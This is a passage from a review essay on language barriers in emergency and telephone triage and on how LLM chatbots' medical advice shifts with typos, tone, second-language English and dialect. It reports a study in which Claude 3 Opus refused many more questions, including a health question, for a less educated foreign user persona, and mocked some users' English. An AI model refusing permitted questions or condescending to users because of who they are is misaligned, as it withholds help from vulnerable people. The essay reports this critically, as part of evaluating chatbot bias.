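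A professional interpreter doesn't have to be in the room. Odedra and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which doctors and families agreed equally well whether they used a telephone interpreter, an interpreter in person or a doctor who spoke the family's language. But emergency departments seldom use professional interpreters. Li, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments*, pooled 28 studies from English-speaking countries and found that professionals interpreted for 29% of the patients who needed it. The rate was 49% for children and 16% for adults, and it showed no sign of rising between 1997 and 2025. It also varied widely between hospitals, and was only 0.3% in one Canadian department.

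The use of professional interpreters also varies by stage of care. In one US department that researchers observed, staff used them for 8 of 10 first assessments by a doctor, but for only 12 of 66 reassessments. A patient whose pain is getting worse may therefore have to report it without that help.

A chatbot should be compared with whatever it would replace. If a hospital used one instead of trained interpreters, the chatbot would have to perform as well as they do. The standard is much lower for an adult who would otherwise rely on a cousin or gestures, or have no help.

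### In the emergency department

Odedra and colleagues searched for studies of language barriers in children's emergency care up to December 2024 and found 24 on safety risks. Twelve concerned discharge and what happened afterwards. Only two concerned registration and triage, and both found gaps in the records. In Australia, staff had noted the use of an interpreter in one of 78 visits by families with limited English. In Germany, the records of 1,430 emergencies contained less about existing illnesses and current medication when there was a language barrier. Such gaps leave a triage nurse with less information, but they don't prove that the nurse chose the wrong triage level.

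Results for later stages of the visit conflict:

- Three studies found that children from families with limited English were more likely to return within 72 hours, and another found no such link. Over a full year, Spanish-speaking families returned less often than English-speaking ones.
- One study found longer visits for children whose parents faced a language barrier, and another found shorter ones.
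- Spanish-speaking families with limited English had higher odds of a burst appendix and were less likely to get early imaging. A 2024 study of diagnostic errors in general found no higher odds from a language barrier alone.

Part of the conflict comes from what researchers chose to measure. A return visit may mean that the doctor missed something, that the parents misunderstood the instructions, or that they followed them and came back when the fever rose. A short visit may mean that the doctor was efficient or careless. Results are more consistent for measures tied more closely to the conversation between doctor and parent. For example, Spanish-speaking parents made more dosing errors at home, even after researchers adjusted for income and health literacy.

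Staff may also make up for a poor patient history by ordering more tests and admitting more patients. *Telephone triage utilization among patients with limited English proficiency* (Njeru, Damodaran and colleagues, 2017) cites a study in which emergency patients with limited English and abdominal pain received three times as many CT scans as fluent patients. In another study it cites, hospitals admitted children with limited English more often than other children who arrived with similar levels of urgency. Extra tests and admissions can catch what the conversation missed, but they take time and money, and CT scans expose patients to radiation.

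### Emergency calls

Emergency dispatchers can't see the patient, so they try to recognise a cardiac arrest from the caller's answers and then talk the caller through chest compressions. Every minute without compressions lowers the patient's chance of survival. *Comparison of Emergency Medical Dispatch Systems for Performance of Telecommunicator-Assisted Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Sanko, Feng and colleagues, 2021) studied 597 cardiac arrest calls in Los Angeles, from three months before and three months after the fire department replaced its dispatch script. Reviewers listened to the recordings and judged whether each caller had limited English.

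| Callers' English | Script | Calls | Average time to recognise the arrest | Callers guided into compressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proficient | Old | 263 | 107 seconds | 50% |
| Limited | Old | 26 | 170 seconds | 27% |
| Proficient | New | 273 | 73 seconds | 60% |
| Limited | New | 35 | 100 seconds | 63% |

With the old script, dispatchers took about a minute longer to recognise a cardiac arrest when the caller had limited English. With the new script, the difference fell to 27 seconds, and callers with limited English gave compressions about as often as other callers. The times compared are geometric means, which give less weight to a few very long calls, and they cover only the arrests that dispatchers recognised.

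With the new script, dispatchers asked fewer questions and skipped any the caller had already answered. They also told callers early on that help was coming, and treated a vague answer about consciousness or breathing as a sign of cardiac arrest. They used telephone interpreters about as often as before (31% of limited-English calls, against 27%). Much of the delay may therefore have come from the questions and not only from the callers' English.

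The before-and-after comparison included only 61 limited-English callers, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Survival did not visibly change, with 3 of 26 patients living to leave hospital under the old script and 4 of 35 under the new one. Treating vague answers as danger signs must cause some false alarms, but Sanko and colleagues could not count them because they studied only confirmed cardiac arrests.

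Delays also occur outside Los Angeles. The review *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* describes a 2021 Australian study in which calls with a language barrier took longer to reach the key points of the protocol. The delays were worst in getting the address and positioning the patient for compressions. Nurses interviewed for *The perspectives of Swedish registered nurses about managing difficult calls* also considered calls with a language barrier harder to assess.

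Some people with limited English may not call 9-1-1 at all. About 10% of the callers in Los Angeles had limited English, compared with 19% of the city's residents, although reviewers listening to calls and a population survey may not classify the same people as having limited English. In *Impact of Primary Spoken Language as a Social Determinant of Health*, a pilot survey, nearly three-quarters of Spanish-speaking respondents expected some problem with calling 9-1-1. Besides language, they mentioned immigration status, cost and fear of doing something wrong.

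### Telephone triage and unusual symptom words

Nurses who give advice by telephone are the closest human comparison to a triage chatbot because they do nearly the same job. Njeru and colleagues examined calls to a primary care network in the US Midwest between January 2012 and June 2013. They compared 587 adults who needed an interpreter with 587 of similar age who did not. Software guided the nurses' questions and recommendations.

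Nurses recommended an urgent appointment, an emergency department or an ambulance to 49.4% of the patients who needed an interpreter and 39.0% of the others. The two groups called about similar main symptoms, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other illnesses. The researchers couldn't measure how severe the symptoms were, and nobody determined the correct level of care for each call, so the extra caution could be over-triage or a sensible response to unclear answers. A chatbot might also recommend more urgent care when a patient writes in broken English.

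Patients who needed an interpreter followed the nurse's advice in 60.9% of cases, compared with 69.4% for other patients. The gap was much wider when the nurse recommended an ambulance or emergency department, with their odds of following that advice 0.28 times those of other patients. They may not have understood the urgency, or they may have feared the bill. A relative or friend had made the call for 34.6% of the patients who needed an interpreter, compared with 6.0% of the others, and those patients were especially unlikely to follow the advice. Trust may matter too. In a Norwegian survey of 100 callers, *Understanding of and adherence to advice after telephone counselling by nurse*, everyone who trusted the nurse followed the advice. Trust differed between fluent callers with Norwegian names and less fluent callers with foreign names, but the survey can't separate the effect of fluency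 from that of foreign background.

Even callers who speak the nurse's language well may describe symptoms in ways the nurse doesn't expect. Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and Egerod (2017), in *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description*, examined under-triaged calls to an out-of-hours service in the Copenhagen region and linked the errors to unusual symptom descriptions and to how callers and call-takers interacted. Fotland, Midtbø and colleagues (2026), in *Correction*, an addition to their review of telephone triage, explain that such descriptions can arise because callers interpret and describe their symptoms based on their knowledge and past experience. For example, someone who once had heartburn may report a heart attack as heartburn.

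The navigators interviewed by Huang and colleagues gave examples of how Spanish varies between countries. A school liaison from Mexico was trying to explain seizures to a boy from Guatemala, who called his condition "falling asleep". A medical student said that even the words for stomach, chest, shoulder and neck vary slightly. The navigators generally thought that patients still got the main point, and that mismatched words mostly made them less comfortable. Mismatched words are a greater concern in triage, where a decision can depend on one word.

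### Judged by how they speak

Prejudice is hard to identify from hospital records, because any of the three mechanisms could explain why a patient with limited English got worse care. A child's appendicitis scan may be late because the parents left out a symptom, a relative mistranslated what they said, or the doctor did not take them seriously.

*Disparities in Rates of Inpatient Mortality and Adverse Events* cites research in which people with English as a second language received fewer recommended services than native speakers, whatever their level of fluency. Lost information can't fully explain this pattern, since little should be lost when fluent speakers talk. Clinicians may have reacted to patients' accents, or to ethnicity, immigration history or type of insurance, which often go together with accent. A direct test of the effect of accent would require clinicians to assess recordings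 in which patients say the same words in different accents.

In *Exploring the challenges to telephone triage in pre-hospital emergency care*, dispatch staff said that an unfamiliar accent or dialect could stop them from giving callers the help they needed. They were describing trouble understanding callers, which is a different problem from looking down on them. Practice or help from a colleague who knows the dialect could fix it.

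Interpreting can also change how believable a patient seems. Divi and colleagues cite a study of nurses who doubled as interpreters for Spanish-speaking patients. In about half of the conversations, serious misunderstandings affected either the doctor's understanding of the symptoms or the credibility of the patient's concerns. Patients may also hold back information because they expect to be judged. One navigator told Huang and colleagues about families who sleep beside their babies but tell the doctor they use a crib, because they know that is the expected answer. The doctor then has no reason to explain how to make bed-sharing safer.

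### What a chatbot would remove, keep or worsen

Huang and colleagues give the most detailed account of how AI tools might fit into this kind of care. They interviewed the 14 navigators for an hour each, using six four-panel storyboards. One showed an AI translator getting idioms and medical terms wrong, and another showed it helping at a short-staffed clinic. The navigators came from eight organisations, and all had used tools such as ChatGPT or Google Translate in their work. The researchers chose not to begin with patients, partly to avoid taking information from a vulnerable group and giving little back. The study therefore reports patients' views second-hand, and the navigators may be more at ease with AI than the people they help.

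The navigators mostly hoped that AI would reduce the loss of information. They agreed that it could translate on demand when no interpreter was available, which would help the many adults who now go without one. One thought that patients would describe embarrassing conditions more fully to a chatbot than to a person, especially if the alternative was doing so in English. Another suggested a tool that listens to the appointment and explains difficult terms on screen, so that patients wouldn't have to interrupt. Patients can also tell a chatbot a long story, whereas doctors in a hurry often want a yes or no answer.

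Still, patients would leave things out, as the fluent users studied by Bean and colleagues did, and a chatbot might miss information that people now catch. Several navigators described patients who nod at the doctor and leave without understanding. *Communication Barriers in Patient-Provider Interactions in Health Care*, a scoping review, also describes this automatic agreement. A navigator who notices the blank look can say, "Remember you told me you had a question about this?", but a text chatbot receives only the word "yes".

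With AI translation, a patient would no longer depend on a relative who edits the message or a child who has to interpret bad news. Regional vocabulary would remain a problem unless the model could translate it. Some errors could also become harder to catch. When a human interpreter hesitates or asks for a repetition, everyone in the room can tell that something is unclear, but a machine translation can be wrong in fluent Spanish. A navigator said that AI translation tools "really only work for bilingual people", who can spot and correct a bad word. Patients with limited English are the least able to do this. Odedra and colleagues found no study that had evaluated AI translation in children's emergency care, so the navigators' hopes and concerns remain untested there.

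Patients might not feel judged by a chatbot, or might at least not fear being judged, but its answers could still reflect people's prejudices. Language models learn from text written by people, and Huang and colleagues cite evidence that the models encode biases about race, language and culture. A biased model could affect far more patients than a prejudiced nurse, who sees only the patients on her shift, because it would treat every user who writes in a certain way alike. However, the model's bias is much easier to measure, because researchers can test it on the same case thousands of times in different wordings.

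Patients who can't or won't use the tool get none of these gains. Navigators said that many clients would describe their symptoms to an AI system but would hesitate to give a phone number or address, or to log in and leave a saved history, often because they feared immigration enforcement. Some could not read Spanish or English. One navigator made a flyer with pictures and a code that families could scan to hear health information in Q'anjob'al, a Mayan language of Guatemala, but many didn't know how to scan it. When clinics asked other Guatemalan patients which language they preferred, they said Spanish, which they understood poorly, because a Spanish interpreter was easier to get, and patients might give a chatbot the same answer.

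## Second-language and informal written English

To measure how much wording affects a chatbot's advice, researchers reword a patient's message without changing its clinical facts and compare the advice for each version. Suppose a man with chest pain writes, "I have had a tight pain in my chest for two hours", and the chatbot tells him to call an ambulance. If he writes "chest rly tight 2 hrs now" instead, it tells him to see a doctor this week. Because the two messages, called a matched pair, contain the same clinical facts, the wording must have changed the advice, unless the chatbot also gives different answers when it is given the same message twice.

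A program can put a message into capital letters without changing its facts, but it is much harder to rewrite the message as second-language English and keep the facts the same. This limits what the experiments can show about patients with limited English.

### Nine ways to rewrite a message

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, rewrote cases from three collections. OncQA supplied 61 GPT-4-generated summaries of cancer patients' records, each with a question from the patient. The second collection had 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors health questions. The third had 1,333 exam-style cases, which the researchers used only to test diagnosis. Because two of their nine changes altered gender, they removed cases where the patient's sex matters medically, such as ovarian and prostate cancer.

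| Change | How the researchers made it |
|---|---|
| Gender swapped | A language model exchanged "he" for "she", "woman" for "man" and so on |
| Gender removed | A language model took out the gender markers |
| Uncertain language | A language model added hedges such as "maybe" and "I think" |
| Colourful language | A language model added exclamations and intensifiers such as "wow" and "really" |
| Exclamation marks | A program put them in place of full stops |
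| Typos | A program inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions in the text |
| Extra spaces | A program inserted one to three spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions |
| Lower case | A program removed all capitals |
| Upper case | A program capitalised everything |

Typos and extra spaces stood for two groups of patients, those with limited English proficiency and those who are less used to technology.

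Four models answered the OncQA and Reddit messages: GPT-4, a large and a small version of Meta's Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a model built for medicine. Each answered every version three times in free text, in the role of a primary care doctor or an oncologist. The small Llama model then extracted from each answer a yes or no to three questions: whether the patient should manage at home, whether the patient should come in to see a clinician, and whether the patient needed a test, referral or other medical resource. Clinicians' answers served as the answer key for 80% of the OncQA cases and 60% of the Reddit cases.

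### Three rates for changed advice

Gourabathina and colleagues summarised the changes with three rates. "More care" means answering no to managing at home, or yes to a visit or a test.

- Treatment shift rate = cases in which the advice changed ÷ *n*
- Reduced care rate = cases in which the advice changed from more care to less ÷ *n*
- Reduced care error rate = cases in which the advice changed from more care to less although the clinician had called for more ÷ *m*

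*n* is the number of cases, and *m* is the number that have a clinician's answer. In an invented example, there are ten cases, and the question is whether the patient should come in.

| Case | Clinician's answer | Advice, original message | Advice, message with typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Visit | Visit | Visit |
| 4 | Visit | Visit | Home |
| 5 | Visit | Home | Visit |
| 6, 7, 8 | Home | Home | Home |
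| 9 | None recorded | Visit | Home |
| 10 | None recorded | Home | Home |

The advice changed in cases 4, 5 and 9, so the treatment shift rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%. In cases 4 and 9 it changed to less care, so the reduced care rate is 20%. Case 4 is the only one in which a clinician's answer showed that the patient needed the visit. There are eight clinician answers, so the reduced care error rate is 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5%.

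Some of these changes would have happened without any typos. Suppose the chatbot is given the original messages a second time and now tells patient 9 to stay at home. Repetition alone then gives a shift rate of 10%, a reduced care rate of 10% and an error rate of zero. The researchers subtracted these baseline rates, so they would report increases of 20, 10 and 12.5 percentage points.

In the same example, the chatbot wrongly kept one patient at home before the typos (case 5) and a different one after (case 4), and its accuracy was 87.5% both times. The third rate, the reduced care error rate, includes the new mistake but not the corrected one. A rise in this rate therefore means that some patients lost care they needed, but not necessarily that more patients went without care overall.

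### Results for single messages

The table gives the results for managing at home, in percentage points above the background and averaged over the four models. The fourth column, which shows changes towards more care, isn't in the paper. It is calculated by subtracting the rate of changes towards less care from the rate of all changes. This works if both rates share the denominator *n*, as their definitions imply, because every changed answer must go towards either less care or more.

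| Change | Advice changed | To less care | To more care | To less care, wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 5.9 |

Colourful language changed the advice most, on this question and the other two. Typos changed the advice about as often as extra spaces did, but mostly towards more care. Their 1.0-point shift towards less care has a margin of error of 2.6 points, so it may be due to chance. On the question of whether to come in, typos shifted some advice towards less care, by 1.9 points, as did extra spaces, by 4.0.

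Removing capital letters caused more patients to miss needed care than adding typos did. Plenty of people type in lower case, whatever their first language, so this result is more worrying for informal English than for limited English. With extra spaces added, errors were about 7% more common for female patients than for male patients.

Overall accuracy on these cases did not change because, as in the invented set, there were about as many new mistakes as corrected ones. A hospital that compared only accuracy before and after the rewording would have missed these changes in individual answers.

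The smaller numbers may be unreliable. Roughly 140 cases had a clinician's answer, so 3 points corresponds to about four patients per model. In the printed example of extra spaces, a woman's message begins "I've dev male eloped a rash". Unless that is a typesetting error, the program inserted stray words along with the spaces.

The paper's check on randomness is also hard to interpret because its text and table contradict each other. The researchers repeated the test with temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, at zero. The text treats the background as zero and reports that the rewording changed 24% of the advice on average. The table gives 24.0% for the background itself, 24.8% for typos on the home-care question and 24.6% for extra spaces. If the table is right, typos and extra spaces had almost no effect at temperature zero.

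### Results for diagnosis in conversations

The models had to name the disease in 1,333 exam-style cases. They either read the case as written or got the information by conversing with GPT-4, which played a patient who knew only the facts of the case. Gourabathina and colleagues did not add uncertain or colourful language to these cases, because clinicians had written them and there was no patient's style to alter.

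| How the model got the information | Average fall in accuracy | Typos | Extra spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the case | 7.5 points | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| One question to the patient | 6.9 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Several questions | 7.6 | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| Read a summary of the conversation | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |

Accuracy fell just as much when the model simply read the case, so the results don't really support the researchers' conclusion that conversation amplifies the problem. The task more likely explains why accuracy fell here but not on the OncQA and Reddit messages, because naming one disease among thousands leaves more room for error than answering yes or no.

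It is also odd that every change lowered scores by about the same amount. In the longer conversations, swapping the patient's gender lowered them by 7.4 points and using capital letters lowered them by 8.0. If typos impaired the models' performance in some particular way, their effect would probably stand out. A cause common to all the altered cases, perhaps in how the researchers processed or scored them, would explain the pattern better.

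### Comparing models with people

A change in advice is easier to judge if one knows whether a doctor would have changed it too. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 36 US medical students and four models on 800 texts. Three students read each text and answered the same three questions. The changes to the texts included uncertain and colourful language but no typos or extra spaces.

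The students recommended managing at home about 37% more often than the models did, and ordered fewer tests. They often disagreed with each other, with an agreement score between 0.2 and 0.4, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The students changed their advice more than the models did when a language model had turned the case into a conversation or a summary, but the models changed theirs more when the case was reworded in another style.

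That last finding depends on mutual information, a statistic that measures how well the answer to one version of a message predicts the answer to the other. This score can be low even when the answers are stable. If a model answers no to home care for all 50 messages in both wordings, its mutual information is zero, because an answer that never varies carries no information. A model that answers yes half the time and reverses one answer in five would score 0.28 bits and look more stable. The real models almost never recommended home care, so their low scores on that question may have little to do with sensitivity to style.

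The September 2026 follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used physicians and a simpler measure. It started with 1,954 cases, including Reddit posts, OncQA messages and exam-style cases, and used up to five versions of each, for a total of 6,232 scenarios. The versions were the original, two changes of gender, a colourful tone and an uncertain tone. Only the Reddit and OncQA messages had their tone changed. The colourful tone was milder than in the first study; for example, "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze" became "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze".

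Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience made 7,356 annotations on 2,454 of the scenarios. No physician saw two versions of the same case. The majority view of the three physicians who read the original was used as the correct answer for every version. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1-32B, MedGemma-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B together produced 226,191 responses.

On the original wording, GPT-4o scored 91.7% and the physicians 90.5%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 85%, so the meaningful range of scores is narrow. The physicians' score is also inflated because each one's vote helped decide the answer key. With three voters and a yes-or-no question, at least two always match the majority, so their average score would be at least 67% even if they read carelessly.

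GPT-4o lost 10.11 points under the colourful tone, and Qwen lost 15.91. The physicians also did worse. The clearest comparison is within the Reddit posts, because real patients wrote the originals and every version comes from the same collection.

| Accuracy on Reddit posts | Original | Colourful tone | Uncertain tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1% | 83.1% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 79.8% | 81.6% |
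| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.1% | 80.8% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.8% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 73.2% | 61.2% | 61.4% |
| MedGemma-27B | 69.5% | 64.2% | 67.9% |

Under the colourful tone, GPT-4o's score fell about twice as much as the physicians' score, while Llama's and MedGemma's fell about as much as the physicians'. Part of the physicians' drop is probably an artefact, because physicians who read the original versions had voted on the answer key, which raised their score, while those who read the colourful version had not.

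MedGemma was the steadiest model across the whole test, but it was also the least accurate on the original wording. A model that is often wrong has less accuracy to lose, so a small drop alone isn't a reason to prefer it.

### Cases in which the physicians' advice stayed the same

Some of these losses may have occurred because the rewriting changed the clinical content. The word "really" might make a pain sound worse, and a good doctor may be right to take a worse pain more seriously. If so, a change in the model's advice would not be an error.

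*Sense and Sensitivity* deals with this by repeating the analysis on only the cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same for both versions. For the changes of tone, this removed 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the question. The table shows the change in accuracy in the remaining cases, averaged across all four kinds of rewriting.

| | Overall | Test or referral | Visit | Managing at home |
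|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +1.4 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.5 | −4.6 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.6 | −6.0 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −15.6 | −16.3 | −6.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −19.5 | −12.5 | −0.7 |

The physicians' row is not very informative, because the researchers picked cases in which the physicians' advice did not change. The other rows show that most of the models still got worse on these cases. With the uncertain tone, GPT-4o's accuracy on whether the patient should come in fell from 96.0% to 86.6%.

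In one of these cases, a cancer patient had found it difficult and painful to swallow for a week. The uncertain version described this as "some difficulty" and asked whether it was "likely" a side effect. The physicians wanted a visit and a test for both versions. Four of the five models recommended the visit and test for the original version but neither for the uncertain one.

Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that two messages can get the same yes or no in this check without being clinically equivalent. A physician might recommend a visit for both, but this afternoon for one and next week for the other.

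### Less care or more

*The Medium is the Message* warns that rewording causes patients to miss care they need, while *Sense and Sensitivity* mainly warns that it leads to care they don't need. Most of this difference comes from what the researchers counted, though it looks like a contradiction because the two papers share a lead author and use the same three questions.

The 2025 study used two rates for changes towards less care and none for changes towards more, on the grounds that lost care is more dangerous. That is reasonable, but it hides the changes towards more care. By the subtraction above, typos changed the advice on managing at home towards more care six times as often as towards less.

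The 2026 study counted both kinds of mistake. It also compared the models with physicians and found that most of the models recommended too much care even on the original wording. The first study could not show this because it compared each model only with itself.

A chatbot can easily recommend the same number of visits after messages are reworded and still make more mistakes. Suppose 85 of 100 patients need a visit. With the original wording, the chatbot recommends a visit to 83 of them and to 9 of the 15 who could stay at home. With the new wording, those numbers are 80 and 12. The total is 92 each time, but with the new wording three more patients miss a visit they need and three more make a needless one.

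The published examples also show shifts in both directions. In one, a Reddit user blamed a spicy lunch for stomach pain. The physicians saw no need for a test, whether they read the original message or a version that sounded less certain. All five models gave the same answer for the original but recommended a test for the less certain version.

For a patient with an emergency, too much caution is safer than too little, but neither study reports how many emergencies the models missed. Both studies' questions distinguish between a visit and no visit, so an ambulance and an appointment next week fall in the same category.

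### Typos are a poor stand-in for limited English

The 2025 study is the only one of the three that claims to represent patients with limited English. It does so with random typos and spaces, without drawing on a sample of second-language writing. In support, it cites two papers on language barriers in health care, one of them about Afaan Oromoo speakers in Addis Ababa. The 2026 study used neither typos nor spaces, and lists broader linguistic and cultural variation as future work.

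In the printed example, the program turned "past few days" into "pastV feWw days" and damaged four of the message's 30 words. Hardly anyone makes mistakes like that, in a first language or a second. More importantly, the grammar and vocabulary are intact, and any reader can restore the original. A spelling checker would catch most of the errors before the patient sent the message.

Second-language English goes wrong in other places, and a spelling checker often sees nothing amiss. The messages in this table are invented.

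| What goes wrong | Message | Possible meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Missing word | "I stop warfarin two days." | He stopped this blood thinner two days ago, or stopped for two days and has restarted |
| Literal translation | "My head is turning." | She is dizzy (as a French speaker would put it), or her head is moving |
| Misused symptom term | "I am constipated since Monday." | He can't empty his bowels, or he has a cold (Spanish "constipado") |
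| Wrong tense | "Yesterday I have strong pain in the chest." | The pain came and went yesterday, or it began yesterday and hasn't stopped |

The last message is the hardest to use in the rewording experiment. If the man is still in pain, the standard English version would be "I have had strong pain in my chest since yesterday." A chatbot that reads his actual message may treat the pain as over and advise an appointment instead of an ambulance. The tense is part of the message's form, but it also indicates whether the symptom is happening now, so researchers cannot add this mistake without changing the clinical facts.

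A physician checking the rewrites, as one did for Fraile Navarro and colleagues, would reject this pair because the timing had changed, which is correct under the experiment's rules. But the real patient would still have sent the message, and rejecting the pair would remove from the test the kind of case in which limited English is most dangerous.

The effect could be large. Suppose a chatbot misses 10% of emergencies described in standard English, and researchers test it on 100 emergencies rewritten in second-language English. The physician rejects 20 of the rewritten messages because their facts have changed. The chatbot misses 8 of the other 80, also 10%, so the researchers report that limited English does no harm. If it would have missed 10 of the rejected 20, the true miss rate is 18%.

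Researchers can use matched pairs to test whether a chatbot treats a patient differently for writing in an unusual way when all the facts are there. To measure how much worse off a patient is for having to write in a second language, including the effect of any information lost or distorted along the way, they have to start from the patient's medical problem rather than a finished text, and let second-language speakers describe it themselves.

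It isn't clear whether the 2025 results overstate or understate the effect of second-language English. Typos may be harder for a model, since random letters break familiar words into unfamiliar pieces, while "Since two hours I have pain" consists of ordinary words in a common pattern. Typos may also be easier, because they never remove a fact, as an ambiguous tense can. A chatbot that notices the ambiguity can ask, "Do you have the pain now?" The 2025 prompt invited the models to say what further information they needed, but the three yes-or-no questions had no place for such a request.

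### Rambling messages

Informal English can also be so wordy that the facts are hard to find. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (Mama, Sheri and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for this problem. A language model described sets of symptoms with known diagnoses in three ways: plainly, with medium "noise" and with heavy noise. Heavy noise meant 150 to 390 words of digressions, hesitations and half-remembered dates. The benchmark contains 3,600 such triplets of descriptions.

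The researchers trained three models to name the diagnosis from the plain versions, then tested them on all three kinds.

| Description | Flan-T5 | BERT | ClinicalBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97.1% | 98.3% | 97.9% |
| Medium noise | 92.5% | 86.7% | 83.8% |
| Heavy noise | 87.1% | 79.2% | 86.2% |

These are small language models of an older type, not chatbots. They were trained only on short, tidy descriptions, so they were bound to have some trouble with long, untidy ones. The result is weak evidence of how a chatbot trained on millions of rambling forum posts would perform.

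The noisy versions also change the facts. In the sample that Mama and colleagues print, a patient with psoriasis, a chronic skin disease, mentions sensitive skin and dented nails. The heavily noisy version adds terrible itching, hives, a high pollen count and a new cat. A doctor reading that might well think of an allergy first. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from sensible responses to misleading new details.

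### Who the user claims to be

A chatbot might respond to a patient's limited English when the patient writes in it or when the patient mentions it. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, studied something close to the second case. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3 multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of the user, and compared the answers with those the models gave without a biography. The test was not medical, since its 1,817 questions came from one set of science exam questions and another about common misconceptions.

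All three models were less accurate on the misconceptions when the biography described a non-native speaker, and did worst when that person also had little education. The most striking result was Claude 3 Opus's refusal rate.

| User in the biography | Questions Claude 3 Opus refused |
|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61% |
| American, highly educated | 3.32% |
| American, less educated | 3.01% |
| Foreign, highly educated | 3.77% |
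| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% |

Being foreign or having little education made almost no difference to Claude's refusal rate on its own, but the combination raised it. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such jump. The researchers also reviewed the refusals and found condescending or mocking language, including imitations of broken English, in 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users. Some of the refused questions were about health. For example, Claude refused to tell a less educated foreign user on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, but answered correctly for everyone else.

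The design mixes the user's identity with his wording. The less educated foreigner is Alexei, from a small Russian village, and his biography includes the sentence "I speak English but not fancy, yes?" The biography therefore gives the model a sample of his English as well as his nationality and limited schooling. The exam question that follows is in perfect standard English, though a real Alexei would have written it himself, in his own English.

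In another part of the study, Poole-Dayan and colleagues came closer to isolating identity by writing pairs of biographies in very similar language, with the same hobbies and interests, that differed only in education. On the science questions, Claude scored 94.8% for the educated Iranian and 69.3% for the less educated one, compared with 94.1% and 91.7% for the American pair. Wording can't explain much of the Iranian gap, so Claude's accuracy evidently depended heavily on what the user said about himself. GPT-4 scored between 95.4% and 96.2% for all four biographies.

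Language models wrote many of the biographies, and the researchers concede that these may be caricatures that exaggerate the effect. Few patients introduce themselves at such length, but a chatbot that stores earlier conversations may already have a record of where a user comes from and how much schooling they have had, even if the current message includes neither.

Separating the two influences takes four versions of each message.

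| | Standard wording | Second-language wording |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the writer | "I have had a tight pain in my chest for two hours." | "Since two hours I have pain in the chest, like closed." |
| First language stated | "My first language is Russian. I have had a tight pain in my chest for two hours." | "My first language is Russian. Since two hours I have pain in the chest, like closed." |

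A difference between the rows would be an effect of identity, and a difference between the columns would be an effect of wording. A developer could address the identity effect by training a model to disregard where a user comes from, but that would not help a model that cannot interpret the word "closed".

None of these five studies made that comparison with a medical question, and none collected messages from second-language writers. The 2025 studies tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, which were already dated when the studies appeared, and even *Sense and Sensitivity*, published in September 2026, tested no model newer than 2025. Claude's 10.9% refusal rate therefore applies to a model from early 2024, and a hospital choosing a chatbot today would need to rerun the test on the product it plans to buy.

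## Regional and social dialects of English

In African American English, which linguists also call African American Language, an uninflected "be" marks a habitual action or state. A patient who writes "my chest be hurting" to a chatbot means that the pain keeps coming back, which "my chest is hurting" does not convey. The patient may or may not be in pain at the moment. To report current pain, the same patient could leave out "is" and write "my chest hurting".

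The messages in this table are invented, but they follow the dialect's rules.

| Message | Meaning | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| "My chest be hurting." | The pain comes back again and again | The next question is what brings it on |
| "My chest hurting." | The pain is there now | The patient may need an ambulance |
| "It don't be hurting when I sit down." | Rest usually stops the pain | This pattern is typical of angina |
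| "I done took my heart pill." | The patient has already taken it | Another dose may be unsafe |

A reader who takes "be hurting" as a mistake for "is hurting" may send someone with a familiar, predictable pain to the emergency department. If the reader instead takes "my chest hurting" as a general complaint rather than as pain happening now, they may book an appointment for someone who is having a heart attack. When the patient speaks instead of typing, speech recognition can also misrecognize the "be".

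Current models can at least detect habitual "be". *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without reasoning, on 100 excerpts from recorded conversations. None of them missed an excerpt with habitual "be", though there were at most 14 such excerpts. But the researchers defined the feature in the prompt and asked only whether it occurred. A model could pass this test and still draw the wrong conclusion from "my chest be hurting" in a medical conversation.

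Dialects also have their own words for symptoms. In the southern United States, someone who "fell out" may have fainted, and someone who "has sugar" has diabetes. In Scotland "boak" means to retch or vomit, and in India "loose motions" means diarrhoea. Most of the experiments below changed grammar and spelling, so they provide little evidence about words like these.

### Searching for the right answer

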